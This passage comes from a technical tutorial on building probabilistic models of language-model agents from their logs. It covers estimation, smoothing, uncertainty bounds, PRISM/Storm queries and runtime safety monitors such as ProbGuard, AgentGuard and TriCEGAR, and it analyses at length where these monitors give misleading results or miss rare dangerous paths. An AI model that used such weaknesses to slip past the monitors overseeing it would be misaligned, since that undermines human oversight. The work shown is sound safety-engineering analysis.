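4. If it fails, take the path that the model checker returns as a counterexample and look it up in the prefix tree. If a logged run followed this path, report a real counterexample and stop.
5. If no logged run followed it, treat the counterexample as spurious. Find where the path departs from the logs, and split the leaf there using the predicate with the highest gain.
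6. Rebuild the model and repeat, until no split is worthwhile or the tree reaches a size limit.

The five-state refund chain from the previous section allows the path U, E, *Done*, which no logged run follows, because its state E combines verified and unverified customers. TriCEGAR would classify this path as spurious and search for a way to split E. Unverified customers in E mostly go on to an identity check, while verified ones go on to another payment attempt. Splitting on "verified" therefore has a high gain, and the algorithm would make the same split an analyst would make by hand.

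Chadha and Viswanathan (2008), in *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes*, developed such a loop for systems whose transitions are all known. A limit of 1% on unauthorised payments may be broken only by the combined probability of many unlikely paths, so their counterexample is a small MDP that breaks the limit by itself, together with a record of which abstract states its states represent. Finding the smallest such MDP is NP-complete, which means that no fast general method is known, but they give a fast algorithm for finding one in which removing any state or transition would remove the violation. Koohestani and colleagues similarly plan to extract the states and transitions that contribute most to the violation.

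To check a counterexample, Chadha and Viswanathan pair each of its states with all the concrete states it represents. They delete any concrete state that cannot match the counterexample's next moves, and repeat this because one deletion may make others necessary. If a state in the counterexample loses all its concrete states, or its initial state loses the system's real starting state, the counterexample is spurious. If the deletions stop first, it is genuine. Either verdict is a proof because the full model is available. Splitting a state may not remove a spurious counterexample immediately, and they give an example where a spurious path survives in a narrower form and needs further splits.

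TriCEGAR checks paths only against the logs, so "spurious" means only that a path has not been observed yet. If a dangerous path were too rare to appear in the logs, TriCEGAR would attribute it to a flaw in the abstraction, and the resulting splits could remove it from the model. Koohestani and colleagues describe the lookup as a way to decide where to refine first, with no guarantee about behaviour outside the logs.

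Long paths make the problem worse. Cho and colleagues report that most of their held-out traces had an overall order of activities that never occurred in training, so looking up complete sequences in a prefix tree of the training logs would have marked most of these real runs as spurious. Shorter counterexamples are more likely to have a match in the logs. If the algorithm keeps splitting, the model may reproduce little beyond its logs. Koohestani and colleagues recognise this risk of overfitting and propose limiting the tree's size and testing on held-out traces.

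They also state that if a property holds on the model, all observed traces satisfy it. This is correct for a rule that permits no violations, because the model includes every transition in the logs, but not for a rule with a probability threshold. If one run in 200 contains an unauthorised payment, the model may well meet a 1% limit on such payments.

### What TriCEGAR has been tested on

The refinement loop has not been implemented yet. The prototype learns the first tree, builds the MDP, queries it with Storm and scores how unusual a run is. Its only evaluation used a simple agent that reads and writes files. Koohestani and colleagues generated 1,000 normal traces from randomised file operations, then 1,000 test traces with anomalies such as extreme lengths, lopsided ratios of reads to writes and malformed file paths. They report that the system detected the unusual lengths and ratios,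 though the ratios produced many false positives. They give no detection or false-positive rates, and no result for the malformed paths.

They suspect that some states cover too many different situations and expect refinement to help, but it may not help much with ratios. Each predicate in the tree tests a single variable, so the tree cannot contain "more writes than reads", and the algorithm uses each variable only once on any path from root to leaf. Recording the ratio as its own variable might work better. The evaluation also includes no computed probabilities of success or failure and no comparison with hand-written states, so we don't yet know whether the learned tree gives better answers than states an analyst could write in an afternoon.

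### Naming the states and keeping them stable

The query `P<0.01 [ !"verified" U "paid" ]` only makes sense if every state is either verified or not. With last-activity merging, "check" is a poor substitute for "verified", because the check may have failed. Some activities don't correspond to anything the agent did. Of the 25 states for SWE-agent, 16 occur only in failed runs, and all 16 come from rare variants in parsing tool output, with names such as "user:versioneer". A cluster called "payment" may contain a few unauthorised payments. The leaves of a tree are the easiest to use in a property because they have exact definitions, provided that the tree includes the right predicates.

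Chadha and Viswanathan avoid the difficulty by merging concrete states only if they carry the same labels, so every term in the property remains either true or false in each abstract state. The same approach would work for agents: an analyst can write the predicates in the safety property by hand, group the logged steps by the values of those predicates, and let an algorithm subdivide each group. Checking the query above this way requires writing only two predicates.

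New traces can add states or change existing ones. On SWE-agent, replay fitness reached 0.99 after 240 traces, but rare commands kept adding new states until about 1,200 traces. Last-activity merging keeps the definitions of existing states, but clustering again or relearning a tree can change all of them. TriCEGAR's prototype rebuilds its model periodically. If the estimated risk of an unauthorised payment rises from 2% to 3% after such a change, the agent may have become worse, or only the states may have changed. The analyst can check by applying the new states to the old logs and recomputing the old risk.

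## Counting transitions and the number of traces needed

Once every logged step has a state, the analyst estimates the chain by counting. The probability of moving from state i to state j is the number of observed moves from i to j, written nᵢⱼ, divided by the number of observed moves out of i:

P(i → j) = nᵢⱼ / nᵢ

In the kitchen example that Wang, Poskitt and colleagues use to explain ProbGuard, 184 steps start with the stove off and the robot in the kitchen. The stove comes on in 31 of them, so the estimated probability that it comes on is 31/184, or about 17%.

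### The refund agent's counts

Suppose the shop has 700 finished runs of its refund agent, labelled with the states U (not verified), V (verified), E (last call failed), *Done* and *Failed*. In this version of the agent, the order details arrive with the customer's message, so the first tool call is the identity check. A rejected check ends the run, and the agent's instructions are to repeat the check after any error.

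| From | Visits | To V | To E | To *Done* | To *Failed* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 700 | 560 (0.8) | 70 (0.1) | 0 | 70 (0.1) |
| V | 690 | 0 | 138 (0.2) | 483 (0.7) | 69 (0.1) |
| E | 260 | 130 (0.5) | 52 (0.2) | 0 | 78 (0.3) |

Checking the totals can catch many counting errors. Every visit to a state either starts a run or follows a move into that state, so the moves into V and E must add up to the number of visits to each. For V, 560 + 130 = 690, and for E, 70 + 138 + 52 = 260. Every run must also end in *Done* or *Failed*, and 483 + 217 = 700. A mismatch usually means the script skipped a step or joined the end of one run to the start of the next.

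### Smoothing

No run went from E straight to *Done*. The agent's instructions rule this out, but language models sometimes ignore instructions, so the table of allowed transitions still permits the move. Smoothing gives such moves a small probability. If kᵢ is the number of allowed moves out of state i, ProbGuard uses

P(i → j) = (nᵢⱼ + α) / (nᵢ + kᵢα)

for the allowed moves and zero for all others, with α = 1. E has five allowed successors, so its denominator becomes 265. The estimate for E to V falls from 50% to 49.4%, and E to *Done* gets 1/265, or 0.4%. With 260 visits, smoothing does little harm.

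Add-one smoothing badly distorts a row with few visits. If a state has 5 observations and 8 allowed successors, the added counts supply 8/13 (62%) of the row's probability. Even if all five observations led to the same successor, that successor gets only 6/13 (46%). If one of the other seven is an unsafe state, each step from this row has an 8% probability of entering it, although no run ever went there.

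TraceToChain has no table of allowed transitions and adds 1 to the count of every possible successor, including success and failure. For one simulated framework, *Measuring the Unmeasurable* reports that a "retry" state leads directly to success 3.4% of the time. The published estimate and interval match one success in 51 visits. Without smoothing, the estimate would be 1/51, or 2.0%, so smoothing raised it by about 70%.

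Even thousands of observations are too few if the transitions that matter are very rare. Wang and colleagues report transition probabilities below 0.001% per control cycle for their simulated car. Suppose the logs contain 9,000 cycles in one state with 8 allowed successors. Smoothing then gives each unseen successor a probability of about 0.011%, at least eleven times the true probability of a transition that rare.

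### Runs that stop early

A run can stop before it succeeds or fails, for example because it reaches a step limit or the server crashes. Statisticians call such runs *censored*, and how an analyst counts them can greatly change the result.

At each step, the slow refund agent from the first section succeeds with probability 7.5%, fails with probability 2.5% and continues with probability 90%. If the shop stops every run after five steps, then out of 1,000 runs about 307 succeed, 102 fail and 590 are still going at the limit. There are three obvious ways to count them.

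- **Drop the unfinished runs.** The finished runs contain about 1,143 steps, so the estimated chance of success per step is 307/1,143, or 27%. The slow agent now looks almost like the quick one, whose chance is 30%, because dropping the unfinished runs removes most of the steps on which the agent carried on.
- **Count them as failures.** The chain then gives a 31% chance of eventual success. This is correct for a limit of five steps and wrong for any other limit.
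- **Keep the steps they contain, but record no ending.** All 1,000 runs together contain about 4,095 steps, and 307/4,095 is 7.5%, the correct value.

TraceToChain uses the third method. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* warns that this can make the estimated chances of success and failure conservative if many runs are unfinished, and puts the share of unfinished runs in its benchmark-derived case study below 10%. The method causes no bias in the example above, because the limit applies regardless of what the agent would have done next.

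The method goes wrong when the reason a run stopped is related to what would have happened next. For instance, a limit on waiting time mostly stops runs during slow calls, which may be about to fail. The analyst can bound the error by considering the extreme cases. Suppose the shop had another 20 runs that stopped in E. If the analyst leaves out their missing next steps, the estimated chance of failing from E is 78/260, or 30%. It rises to 98/280, or 35%, if all 20 would have failed next, and falls to 78/280, or 28%, if none would have. A shop that needs a more precise answer has to find out why those runs stopped.

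### How uncertain the probabilities are

The estimated probability of moving from E to V is 0.50, based on 260 visits to E. For a probability p estimated from n independent visits, the 95% interval extends about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) to either side, which here is 0.06. With 30 traces instead of 700, the agent would visit E only about 11 times, and the interval around the same estimate would run from 0.21 to 0.79.

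This formula works badly for small counts and for probabilities near zero. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* uses a *Dirichlet posterior* instead. A Dirichlet distribution is a probability distribution over whole rows, which are lists of probabilities that add up to 1. Before looking at the data, the analyst treats all possible rows as equally likely. After counting, the distribution has one parameter per successor, equal to that successor's count plus 1. For E, the parameters are 131 for V, 53 for E, 79 for *Failed* and 1 each for U and *Done*. The mean of this distribution is the smoothed estimate with α = 1, so the interval and the estimate come from the same distribution.

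Each entry of the row then follows a Beta distribution whose parameters are the entry's own parameter and the sum of the others. For E to V these are 131 and 134, which gives a 95% interval from 43% to 55%. For E to *Done*, which never occurred, the interval runs from 0.01% to 1.4%. If 30 traces gave 11 visits to E, with 6 moves to V, 2 to E and 3 to *Failed*, the interval for E to V would run from 21% to 68%. On TraceToChain's controlled traces, the intervals for moves between states were typically about 11 points wide, and the widest was 34 points.

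The Dirichlet interval treats every visit as independent, but steps from the same run are often correlated. If the 52 moves from E to E all came from four runs during an outage of the identity service, with 13 failed retries in each, the formula would still count them as 52 independent observations.

A *bootstrap over whole traces* takes this into account. The analyst draws 700 traces at random, with replacement, from the 700 in the log, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They recount the transitions, refit the chain and repeat this perhaps a thousand times. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. In the outage example, the number of moves from E to E would range from about 13 to 104, depending on how often the four runs were drawn. Resampling single steps would give a range of only 39 to 65, which is far too narrow. The refitted chains also give an interval for any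 quantity a model checker computes from them.

Whole traces can be related, for example when several agents work in a shared environment. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) builds a Markov chain of agents' tool calls in ten separate simulated worlds. It pools the counts for the main estimate, then refits the chain for each world to measure how much the probabilities vary between worlds. A shop could similarly resample whole days if outages affect many customers at once. The same study includes a state only if it has at least 20 visits. That minimum is sensible for drawing a diagram, but with 20 visits, a probability near one half would still have an interval of about 22 percentage points on either side.

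An event that never occurs in the logs can still have a nonzero probability. If an agent completes 30 independent runs without a failure, a true failure rate as high as 9.5% is compatible with the data at 95% confidence, because 0.905³⁰ is about 0.05. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% would take 299 runs without a failure.

### Bounds for a single question

An analyst can also start from the desired accuracy and work out how many traces to collect. A *PAC bound* does this, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". It gives a number of samples that keeps the error below ε with confidence 1 − δ. For the chance that a run satisfies one fixed property, Hoeffding's inequality gives

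n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives 185 runs. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) uses the same formula for Markov chains and also allows for stopping runs early. If stopping at a certain length changes the probability by at most ε, the total error is at most 2ε.

ProbGuard relies on two bounds that Bazille and co-authors published in 2020. The weaker one applies to a single probability measured from the start of a run, such as the chance of reaching a failure. It needs no smoothing and no more runs than estimating that chance directly from the share of runs that fail.

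A monitor, however, evaluates its query in the middle of a run. In the refund chain, 10% of runs go from U to E, and another 16% go to V and then to E, so 26% reach E. To collect 185 runs that pass through E, the shop needs about 710 runs in total. For a state that one run in a hundred reaches, it would need 18,500.

### The conditioning number

The stronger bound covers every reachability question about the chain, from any state. It is much harder to satisfy because small errors in the transition probabilities can grow into large errors in the answer. Suppose that in each control cycle a car has a 0.01% chance of colliding and a 0.01% chance of arriving, and otherwise stays in the same state. It collides in half of all runs. If the analyst estimates the collision probability per cycle as 0.005% instead, the calculated collision rate is only a third of runs, an error of about 17 percentage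 points.

The *conditioning number*, B, measures how strongly a chain can magnify errors in this way. For a given target, such as *Failed*, it depends on the states from which a run might still either reach the target or miss it. It is one divided by the smallest chance, among these states, that the next step decides which happens. If one step can't decide the outcome from some state, the calculation allows more steps and divides their number by the smallest chance of deciding it within them. B is the largest value over all targets. For the car it is at least 1/0.0002, or 5,000. For the refund agent it is about 10, because a run in U has only a 10% chance of ending at its next step.

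Every state i then needs at least this many visits:

nᵢ ≥ (1.1 × B)² × H, where H = (2/ε²) × ln(2/δ′) × [¼ − (|½ − p| − ⅔ε)²]

Here δ′ is δ divided by the number of states, and p is the probability in the row closest to one half. H is the number of visits needed to estimate the row itself to within ε. For state E, with an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, H is about 260, which is also the number of visits to E in the 700 runs. The factor in front of H is 11², or 121, so the stronger bound requires about 31,000 visits to E, or about 85,000 runs.

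This figure is pessimistic. From any of the three working states, a run has at least a 76% chance of ending within two steps. The proof also works with two steps, which gives a conditioning number of 2/0.76, or about 2.6, and a requirement of about 6,000 runs, still more than eight times as many as the shop has.

ProbGuard adds 1 per successor in every row, which changes the estimates little after thousands of visits but a lot after five. The theorem behind the stronger bound adds much smaller counts to rows with few visits, so that smoothing causes at most a tenth of the allowed error in a row. In the earlier row with five observations and eight allowed successors, it would add about 0.0008 per successor if all five observations had the same successor.

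### ProbGuard's 30 traces

Wang and colleagues calculate how many traces ProbGuard would need for an error of 0.1 with 95% confidence.

| Domain | Conditioning number | Estimate used for the bound | Traces required | Traces used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household robots | 1.0 to 481 | smoothed | 530 to 100,000 | 30 per task |
| Driving | 10 million to 100 million | plain counts | 185 to 1,016 | 30 per scenario |

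The difference between the domains comes from how long the robot and the car stay in one state. A household robot picks up an object, opens a cupboard and puts the object away, so it keeps moving to new states. The car stays in the same state with a probability above 99.9% per cycle. With a conditioning number of 10 million, the factor (1.1 × B)² exceeds 100 trillion. Wang and colleagues therefore use plain counts for driving and accept the weaker bound. With plain counts, the chain assigns probability zero to every transition missing from the traces.

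The lower driving figure of 185 is the same as Hoeffding's. Wang and colleagues don't explain why some scenarios need up to 1,016 traces, though rarely visited states may be one reason. For the worst household task, the real requirement may be well above 100,000 traces. With a conditioning number of 481, the formula requires more than 12 million visits to every state. For 100,000 traces to be enough, each would have to visit every state more than 120 times on average, which seems unlikely for short household tasks.

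Either way, 30 traces are far too few. With 30 runs, Hoeffding's inequality allows an error of up to 25 percentage points at 95% confidence, more than the 20 points between neighbouring safety thresholds in ProbGuard's tests. The many steps in each driving trace help little, because thirty one-minute drives contain 18,000 control cycles but at most 30 collisions. Wang and colleagues say they chose a small budget to test whether the warnings would be useful in practice, and that this budget does not certify the learned chains.

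### Errors that more traces do not remove

The proof of ProbGuard's guarantee assumes that the agent is a Markov chain over the chosen states, so, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, the guarantee doesn't cover errors from a poor choice of states. Suppose that half the visits to E involve verified customers, who move on to V 80% of the time, and half involve unverified customers, who do so 20% of the time. The chain gives 50% for both. After a million runs, the interval around 50% will be very narrow, but the estimate will still be 30 points too low for verified customers and 30 points too high for unverified ones. Finding such errors requires separate tests of the Markov property.

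The stronger bound also assumes that the analyst knows exactly which transitions are possible. The designer of a communication protocol usually knows this. For a language-model agent, the table of allowed transitions excludes only those that the domain's rules make impossible, so it may include many transitions that the agent would never make.

The bound applies only to the mix of tasks in the traces. ProbGuard's learning procedure samples inputs uniformly by default, but developers can change this if they know how often each kind of input occurs. If most of a shop's customers are honest but it tests its refund agent on equal numbers of fraud attempts and honest complaints, the resulting chain will overstate how often identity checks fail among real customers.

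## Putting questions to PRISM or Storm

The refund agent's 700 runs gave a chain of five states. PRISM and Storm can both read the following description of it.

```
dtmc

module refund
  // 0 = U, 1 = V, 2 = E, 3 = Done, 4 = Failed
  s : [0..4] init 0;

  [] s=0 -> 0.8:(s'=1) + 0.1:(s'=2) + 0.1:(s'=4);
  [] s=1 -> 0.2:(s'=2) + 0.7:(s'=3) + 0.1:(s'=4);
  [] s=2 -> 0.5:(s'=1) + 0.2:(s'=2) + 0.3:(s'=4);
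  [] s>2 -> (s'=s);
endmodule

label "done" = (s=3);
label "failed" = (s=4);

rewards "steps"
  s<3 : 1;
endrewards
```

The first line declares a discrete-time Markov chain. In PRISM, a module consists of variables, which describe the possible states, and commands, which describe how the state changes. This module's only variable, s, starts at 0. Each command has a condition before the arrow and the possible next values of s, with their probabilities, after it. The last command keeps the chain in *Done* or *Failed* once it gets there, which makes those states absorbing. The `rewards` block assigns a reward of 1 to every step that starts in U, V or E, so that the program can count steps.

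The shop might ask four questions about this model.

- Does the run ever end in a refund? `P=? [ F "done" ]`
- Does it end in a refund within five steps? `P=? [ F<=5 "done" ]`
- Does it stay out of *Failed* for good? `P=? [ G !"failed" ]`
- How many steps does it take on average? `R=? [ F ("done" | "failed") ]`

| Starting state | Ever refunded | Refunded within 5 steps | Never fails | Expected steps |
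|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0.69 | 0.674 | 0.69 | 2.36 |
| V | 0.80 | 0.794 | 0.80 | 1.43 |
| E | 0.50 | 0.486 | 0.50 | 2.14 |

By default, PRISM reports only the result for the initial state, which is U here. To get the result for another state, the analyst adds a filter, such as `filter(state, P=? [ F "done" ], s=2)` for E. A monitor needs these other results because it queries the model in the middle of a run.

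### Solving for eventual success by hand

Let u, v and e be the chances of ever reaching *Done* from U, V and E. Each is a weighted average of the chances after the next step:

u = 0.8v + 0.1e

v = 0.7 + 0.2e

e = 0.5v + 0.2e

The third equation gives 0.8e = 0.5v, so e = 0.625v. Putting this into the second gives v = 0.7 + 0.125v, so v = 0.80. Then e = 0.50, and u = 0.64 + 0.05 = 0.69. The model uses the plain counts. With ProbGuard's add-one smoothing, u would be 0.688, so smoothing hardly matters for this chain.

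*Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems* (Katoen, 2015) describes reachability probabilities as the unique solution of such a system of equations. To make the solution unique, a model checker first has to find the states that cannot reach the target and set their probabilities to zero. *Failed* is one of these states, and without this step its equation would be f = f, which is true for any number.

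*Measuring the Unmeasurable* gets the same answers from the *fundamental matrix*, N = (I − Q)⁻¹, where Q is the table of probabilities for moves among U, V and E, and I is the identity matrix. Each entry of N is an expected number of visits. A run that starts in U visits U once, V 0.986 times and E 0.371 times on average. These add up to 2.36, the expected number of steps. Only V leads to *Done*, with probability 0.7, so the chance of success is 0.986 × 0.7 = 0.69.

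For large models, a checker often uses value iteration, which starts with a guess and updates it repeatedly until it barely changes. Hensel and colleagues list premature stopping as a known weakness of the standard version. This can matter for chains that rarely leave a state, such as ProbGuard's driving chains. Suppose a car has a one-in-a-million chance of colliding in each control cycle and the same chance of arriving. It collides in half of all runs, but if the checker starts from zero and stops when an update changes the answer by less than a millionth of its value, it will stop at one third. Storm has methods that avoid this error, and it can also use exact fractions.

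### Step limits, failures and run lengths

To find the chance of success within a given number of steps, the program starts with all the probability in U and moves it along the chain one step at a time, without solving any equations. After one step, V holds 0.8, E holds 0.1 and *Failed* holds 0.1. After two, *Done* holds 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

| Step limit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
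| Chance of a refund | 0 | 0.56 | 0.595 | 0.658 | 0.674 | 0.69 |

Allowing a third step raises the probability of success by only 0.035, but allowing a fourth raises it by another 0.063. To succeed in exactly three steps, a run has to fail its first identity check, pass the second and then pay. Success in four steps is more common, and usually means that the run passed the first check, failed to pay, repeated the check and then paid. A shop that raises its limit from two steps to three would gain little, and might wrongly conclude that a limit of four isn't worth trying.

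PRISM can also do arithmetic with queries. PRISM's *The P operator* gives the example of dividing one probability by another to get a conditional probability. Here, `P=? [ F<=2 "done" ] / P=? [ F "done" ]` returns 0.81, so 81% of refunds arrive within two steps.

The chance of never failing equals the chance of a refund because every run eventually ends in *Done* or *Failed*. The two chances differ under a step limit. After two steps, 56% of runs have succeeded, 21% have failed and 23% are still going, so `P=? [ G<=2 !"failed" ]` returns 0.79. The two also differ if the shop gives unauthorised payments their own state. If 7 of the 217 failed runs were payments to unverified customers, the chance of never making such a payment would be 99%.

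The query `R=? [ F "done" ]`, for the expected number of steps, returns infinity. According to PRISM's *Reward-based properties*, the expected reward is infinite whenever the chance of reaching the target is below 1, and 31% of refund runs never reach *Done*. For a finite answer, the target has to include both endings. If the shop wants the average length of successful runs only, it needs a conditional query, which Storm supports and which gives 2.41 steps.

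### Deadlines as a countdown

Some rules contain a deadline, such as "after X, Y must happen within K steps". PCTL allows only one temporal operator inside each P, so it cannot directly express the probability that every X is followed by Y in time. Wang and colleagues handle this with a small automaton that runs alongside the chain and counts down the remaining steps.

One of their traffic rules requires a car to start moving within 100 control cycles, or 10 seconds, once the light is green and no vehicle or pedestrian with priority is ahead. The automaton for this rule has 103 states.

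- **Idle**: no deadline is running. If the light is green, the way is clear and the car is not moving, the automaton goes to *wait(100)*.
- **Wait(100)** down to **wait(0)**: a deadline is running. If the car moves, the automaton returns to *idle*. Otherwise it counts down by one, and from *wait(0)* it goes to *violated*.
- **Violated**: the car missed a deadline. This state is absorbing.

Each state of the combined model is a pair, such as "green light, car stationary" with *wait(37)*. A chain with 8 states gives up to 824 pairs. The deadline rule is now a plain safety rule, "never enter *violated*", and the query is `P=? [ G !"viol" ]`.

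The refund agent's model is small enough to check by hand. Suppose the shop requires a successful tool call within two steps of any failed one. A run that enters E then has two steps to reach V. It reaches V at the first step with probability 0.5, or stays in E and reaches V at the second with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so it meets the deadline 60% of the time. Let a be the probability that a run in V never breaks the rule. The run ends at the next step with probability 0.8 and otherwise enters E, so a = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6a, which gives a ≈ 0.91. For a run in U, the probability of never breaking the rule is 88%.

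The countdown in Wang and colleagues' paper is one step too long. The automaton enters *wait(100)* in the cycle when the light turns green and reaches *wait(0)* 100 cycles later, so a car that starts moving in cycle 101 still satisfies the rule. The extra tenth of a second hardly matters in a ten-second limit, but another of their rules gives a car only two cycles to stop at a red light, and the same automaton would allow three. Starting the countdown at K − 1 would fix this.

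The rule may also be stricter than intended. Once the countdown has started, only the car's movement stops it. If a pedestrian steps onto the road one second after the light turns green and takes ten seconds to cross, a car that waits for them breaks the rule.

A countdown also doesn't correct a chain that has only one waiting state. If a car always starts between 20 and 40 cycles after the light turns green, and after 30 on average, such a chain still gives the car a 3.4% chance of missing the 100-cycle deadline.

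### Computing the answers in advance

At every decision, ProbGuard needs the probability that the agent will stay safe. Computing it with PRISM each time took an average of 430 milliseconds for the household robot, compared with 0.07 milliseconds to turn the observation into a row of ones and zeros and 0.6 milliseconds to read and write data.

However, the chain doesn't change while the robot works, so the answer depends only on the current state. ProbGuard therefore computes the answers for all states in advance and looks them up. With this table, the overhead per decision was 13 milliseconds for 8 states, 28 for 16 and under 50 for 32. Wang and colleagues call this a constant-time lookup, but the overhead roughly doubles when the number of states doubles, so they probably measured more than the lookup. The delay is small compared with the time a language model takes to choose an action.

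The monitor has less time to run in a car. In the driving tests, each check took about 101 milliseconds, slightly more than one control cycle. Wang and colleagues suggest running the monitor only once every ten cycles. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 14 metres between checks.

### Forgetting to end the task

A common error is to leave the end of a task out of the model. Suppose a household robot finishes cooking and the log continues while it stands in the kitchen with the stove off. If the analyst treats this as an ordinary state, the chain may give it a small chance of moving to the unsafe state at every step. If that chance is 0.001, the probability of a violation is 9.5% within 100 steps, 63% within 1,000 and 100% in the limit. If all runs finish or fail, `P=? [ G !"unsafe" ]` then returns 0 from every state, and a monitor that raises an alarm when this probability is below some threshold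 above zero will always raise one.

Smoothing can create such a leak even if the robot never did anything unsafe. Suppose the logs contain 998 steps in which the robot stood still after finishing its task, and the table of allowed transitions permits only two moves from there, staying put or entering the unsafe state. Adding one to both counts gives the unsafe move a probability of 1/1,000.

The analyst can fix this by making the end of the task absorbing, as the refund model does for *Done* and *Failed*. If the task has no natural end, the analyst can ask about a fixed number of steps instead. Comparing queries with and without a step limit is also a quick way to find the error. If the chance of staying safe is about 90% over the length of a typical run but zero without a limit, the model probably has this error.

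TraceToChain also smooths the transitions to success and failure, which can make success look reachable from a dead end. In the simplest case, a chain's only working state is a retry loop, and all 100 logged steps from that state lead back to it. After smoothing, each step has a 1/103 chance of success and the same chance of failure, so the probability of eventual success is 50%, even though no logged run ever left the loop.

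### AgentGuard, a model that changes during the run

ProbGuard learns its chain before the agent runs. Koohestani (2025), in *AgentGuard*, argues that a model checked in advance may no longer be right once the agent meets new conditions, so AgentGuard keeps updating its model during the run. The model is an MDP whose actions are the agent's tool calls, and each call's possible results have probabilities. For example, running a test suite may lead to a pass, a failure or a timeout.

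The design has four parts.

1. A trace monitor records the agent's calls to the language model, its tool calls and their results. It turns them into events that consist of a state, an action and the next state.
2. A learner adds each event to its counts and updates the transition probabilities.
3. Storm checks the current MDP against a list of queries.
4. A dashboard displays the answers to a human overseer. It can also send an alert or trigger an automatic response when an answer crosses a threshold.

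To use AgentGuard, the developer lists the states, actions and queries in a configuration file and adds a logging call to the agent's code. A background thread then collects the events, translates the MDP into PRISM's language and calls Storm at intervals. A table like ProbGuard's would go out of date whenever the probabilities changed, so AgentGuard has to check the whole model again. Koohestani acknowledges that rechecking could become slow for complex agents and suggests algorithms that recompute only what has changed.

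The demonstration uses RepairAgent, a language-model agent that uses 14 tools to fix software bugs. Its states include "understand the bug", "collect information" and "try to fix the bug", as well as two end states, one for success and one for failure. Koohestani proposes three queries.

- The maximum probability of success, as an estimate of how likely a fix is. A low value would call for intervention.
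- The minimum expected number of cycles, as an estimate of time and cost. A very high value would suggest that the agent is stuck in a loop.
- `Pmax=? [ G !"write_fix" ]`, as the probability that the agent never writes a fix.

The paper doesn't report answers to these queries or test whether acting on the answers would have helped. There is also a problem with what the queries measure.

### What a maximum means when the choices are the agent's own

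In an MDP, a *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each situation. PRISM defines `Pmax` and `Pmin` as the highest and lowest probabilities over all policies, so neither depends on how often the agent chose each action. In Koohestani's example, AgentGuard learns that an agent, after forming a hypothesis, searches the code base 75% of the time and looks for similar function calls 25% of the time. This split doesn't affect `Pmax` or `Pmin`, because a policy may pick the same tool every time.

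This makes the queries unsuitable for their intended uses. Suppose RepairAgent reads the same file fifty times when it could have written a fix after the first. The minimum expected number of cycles stays low because it is calculated for an agent that takes the quickest route. The third query has the opposite problem. If reading a file always leads back to the same state, one possible policy is to read forever and never write a fix. The maximum is therefore 1, even for an agent that writes a fix in every run.

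For example, suppose a refund agent has two actions, and 80% of its cases are easy. It refunds the easy cases directly, which works 90% of the time, and escalates the hard 20% to a human, which works 50% of the time. Its true success rate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. Now suppose the analyst's MDP has a single state for "request received", which doesn't record whether the case is easy or hard. In this state, refunding succeeds with probability 0.9 and escalating with probability 0.5. The maximum success probability is therefore 0.9, for a policy of always refunding.

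The agent never tried this policy on hard cases, so we can't tell from the logs how well it would work there. If direct refunds worked in only 30% of hard cases, always refunding would succeed 78% of the time, worse than the agent does now. The minimum of 0.5 has the same weakness. If humans settled 95% of easy cases, always escalating would succeed 86% of the time.

If the analyst splits the state into easy and hard cases, the logs contain only one action for each. The MDP then has no choices, so the maximum and minimum success probabilities are both 0.82. The analyst can also get the agent's actual success rate by keeping the single state and weighting each action by how often the agent chose it, which turns the MDP back into a Markov chain.

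Queries with a threshold are just as easy to misread. On an MDP, PRISM treats `P>=0.8 [ F "done" ]` as true only if every policy meets the threshold. The query is therefore false for the single-state model, although the agent itself succeeds 82% of the time.

In the refund example, the agent can see whether a case is hard, but the policy can't depend on that information. The reverse can also happen, because the analysis of an MDP usually lets the policy depend on anything in the state, including information that the real decision-maker lacks. Hensel and colleagues point this out and mention games such as Mastermind, where an opponent who knows the secret has a trivial strategy. Similarly, if the analyst adds "the payment service is down" to the state from the server logs, the best policy will wait until the service is back. The agent can't follow this policy if it doesn't know about the outage.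 Partially observable MDPs, which Storm also supports, restrict policies to what the decision-maker can observe.

A maximum is still useful for suggesting improvements. PRISM can output the policy that achieves it, and the shop could then test direct refunds on a few hard cases. Maxima and minima also make sense when the choices belong to someone whose behaviour the analyst doesn't want to predict, such as a fraudster. The maximum chance of an unauthorised payment then covers the worst the fraudster could do, provided the model includes all the fraudster's options and the right probabilities for each.

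### TriCEGAR's upper and lower envelopes

TriCEGAR, which learns its states from the logs, uses Storm to compute the maximum probability of success and the minimum probability of failure. Koohestani and colleagues say that the open choices represent uncertainty about which tools the deployed agent will pick. They describe the results as upper and lower envelopes over the possible ways of choosing tools, and as conservative risk indicators. They publish no values for either probability.

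I don't think "conservative" is the right word, because both numbers assume that the agent makes the best possible choices. In the refund example, the minimum probability of failure is 10%, while the agent actually fails in 18% of runs. TriCEGAR can warn the developer when this minimum exceeds a threshold, but with a threshold of 15% it would give no warning. The maximum probability of failure, which is 50% here, would be a cautious indicator.

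The minimum can even be zero for an agent that fails often. Suppose the refund agent can look up an order any number of times without changing its state. A policy that repeats the lookup forever never fails, so the minimum probability of failure from that state is 0. To avoid this, the state could include the number of steps so far, and a run could count as failed once it exceeds its budget. Koohestani and colleagues mention exceeding a budget as a possible definition of failure.

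Small samples also make the maximum too high. TriCEGAR estimates its probabilities from plain counts, so an action that succeeded the only time the agent tried it gets a success probability of 1. The maximum is then taken from whichever actions happened to do well. Suppose a state offers ten actions, each of which works half the time, and the agent has tried each one five times. There is an 87% chance that at least one action worked four or five times, which would make the maximum 0.8 or higher when the true maximum is 0.5. Smoothing would reduce this error. Koohestani and colleagues chose plain counts so that the model contains only observed behaviour, which suits their other use for it, detecting unusual runs.

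### Using the language model as the policy

If we can query the agent for its action, we don't need to maximise over its choices. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, query the agent in this way for small tasks whose rules are fully known. One is Frozen Lake, in which a player must cross a 4 × 4 grid of ice without falling into a hole. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability about one third and otherwise slips to one side.

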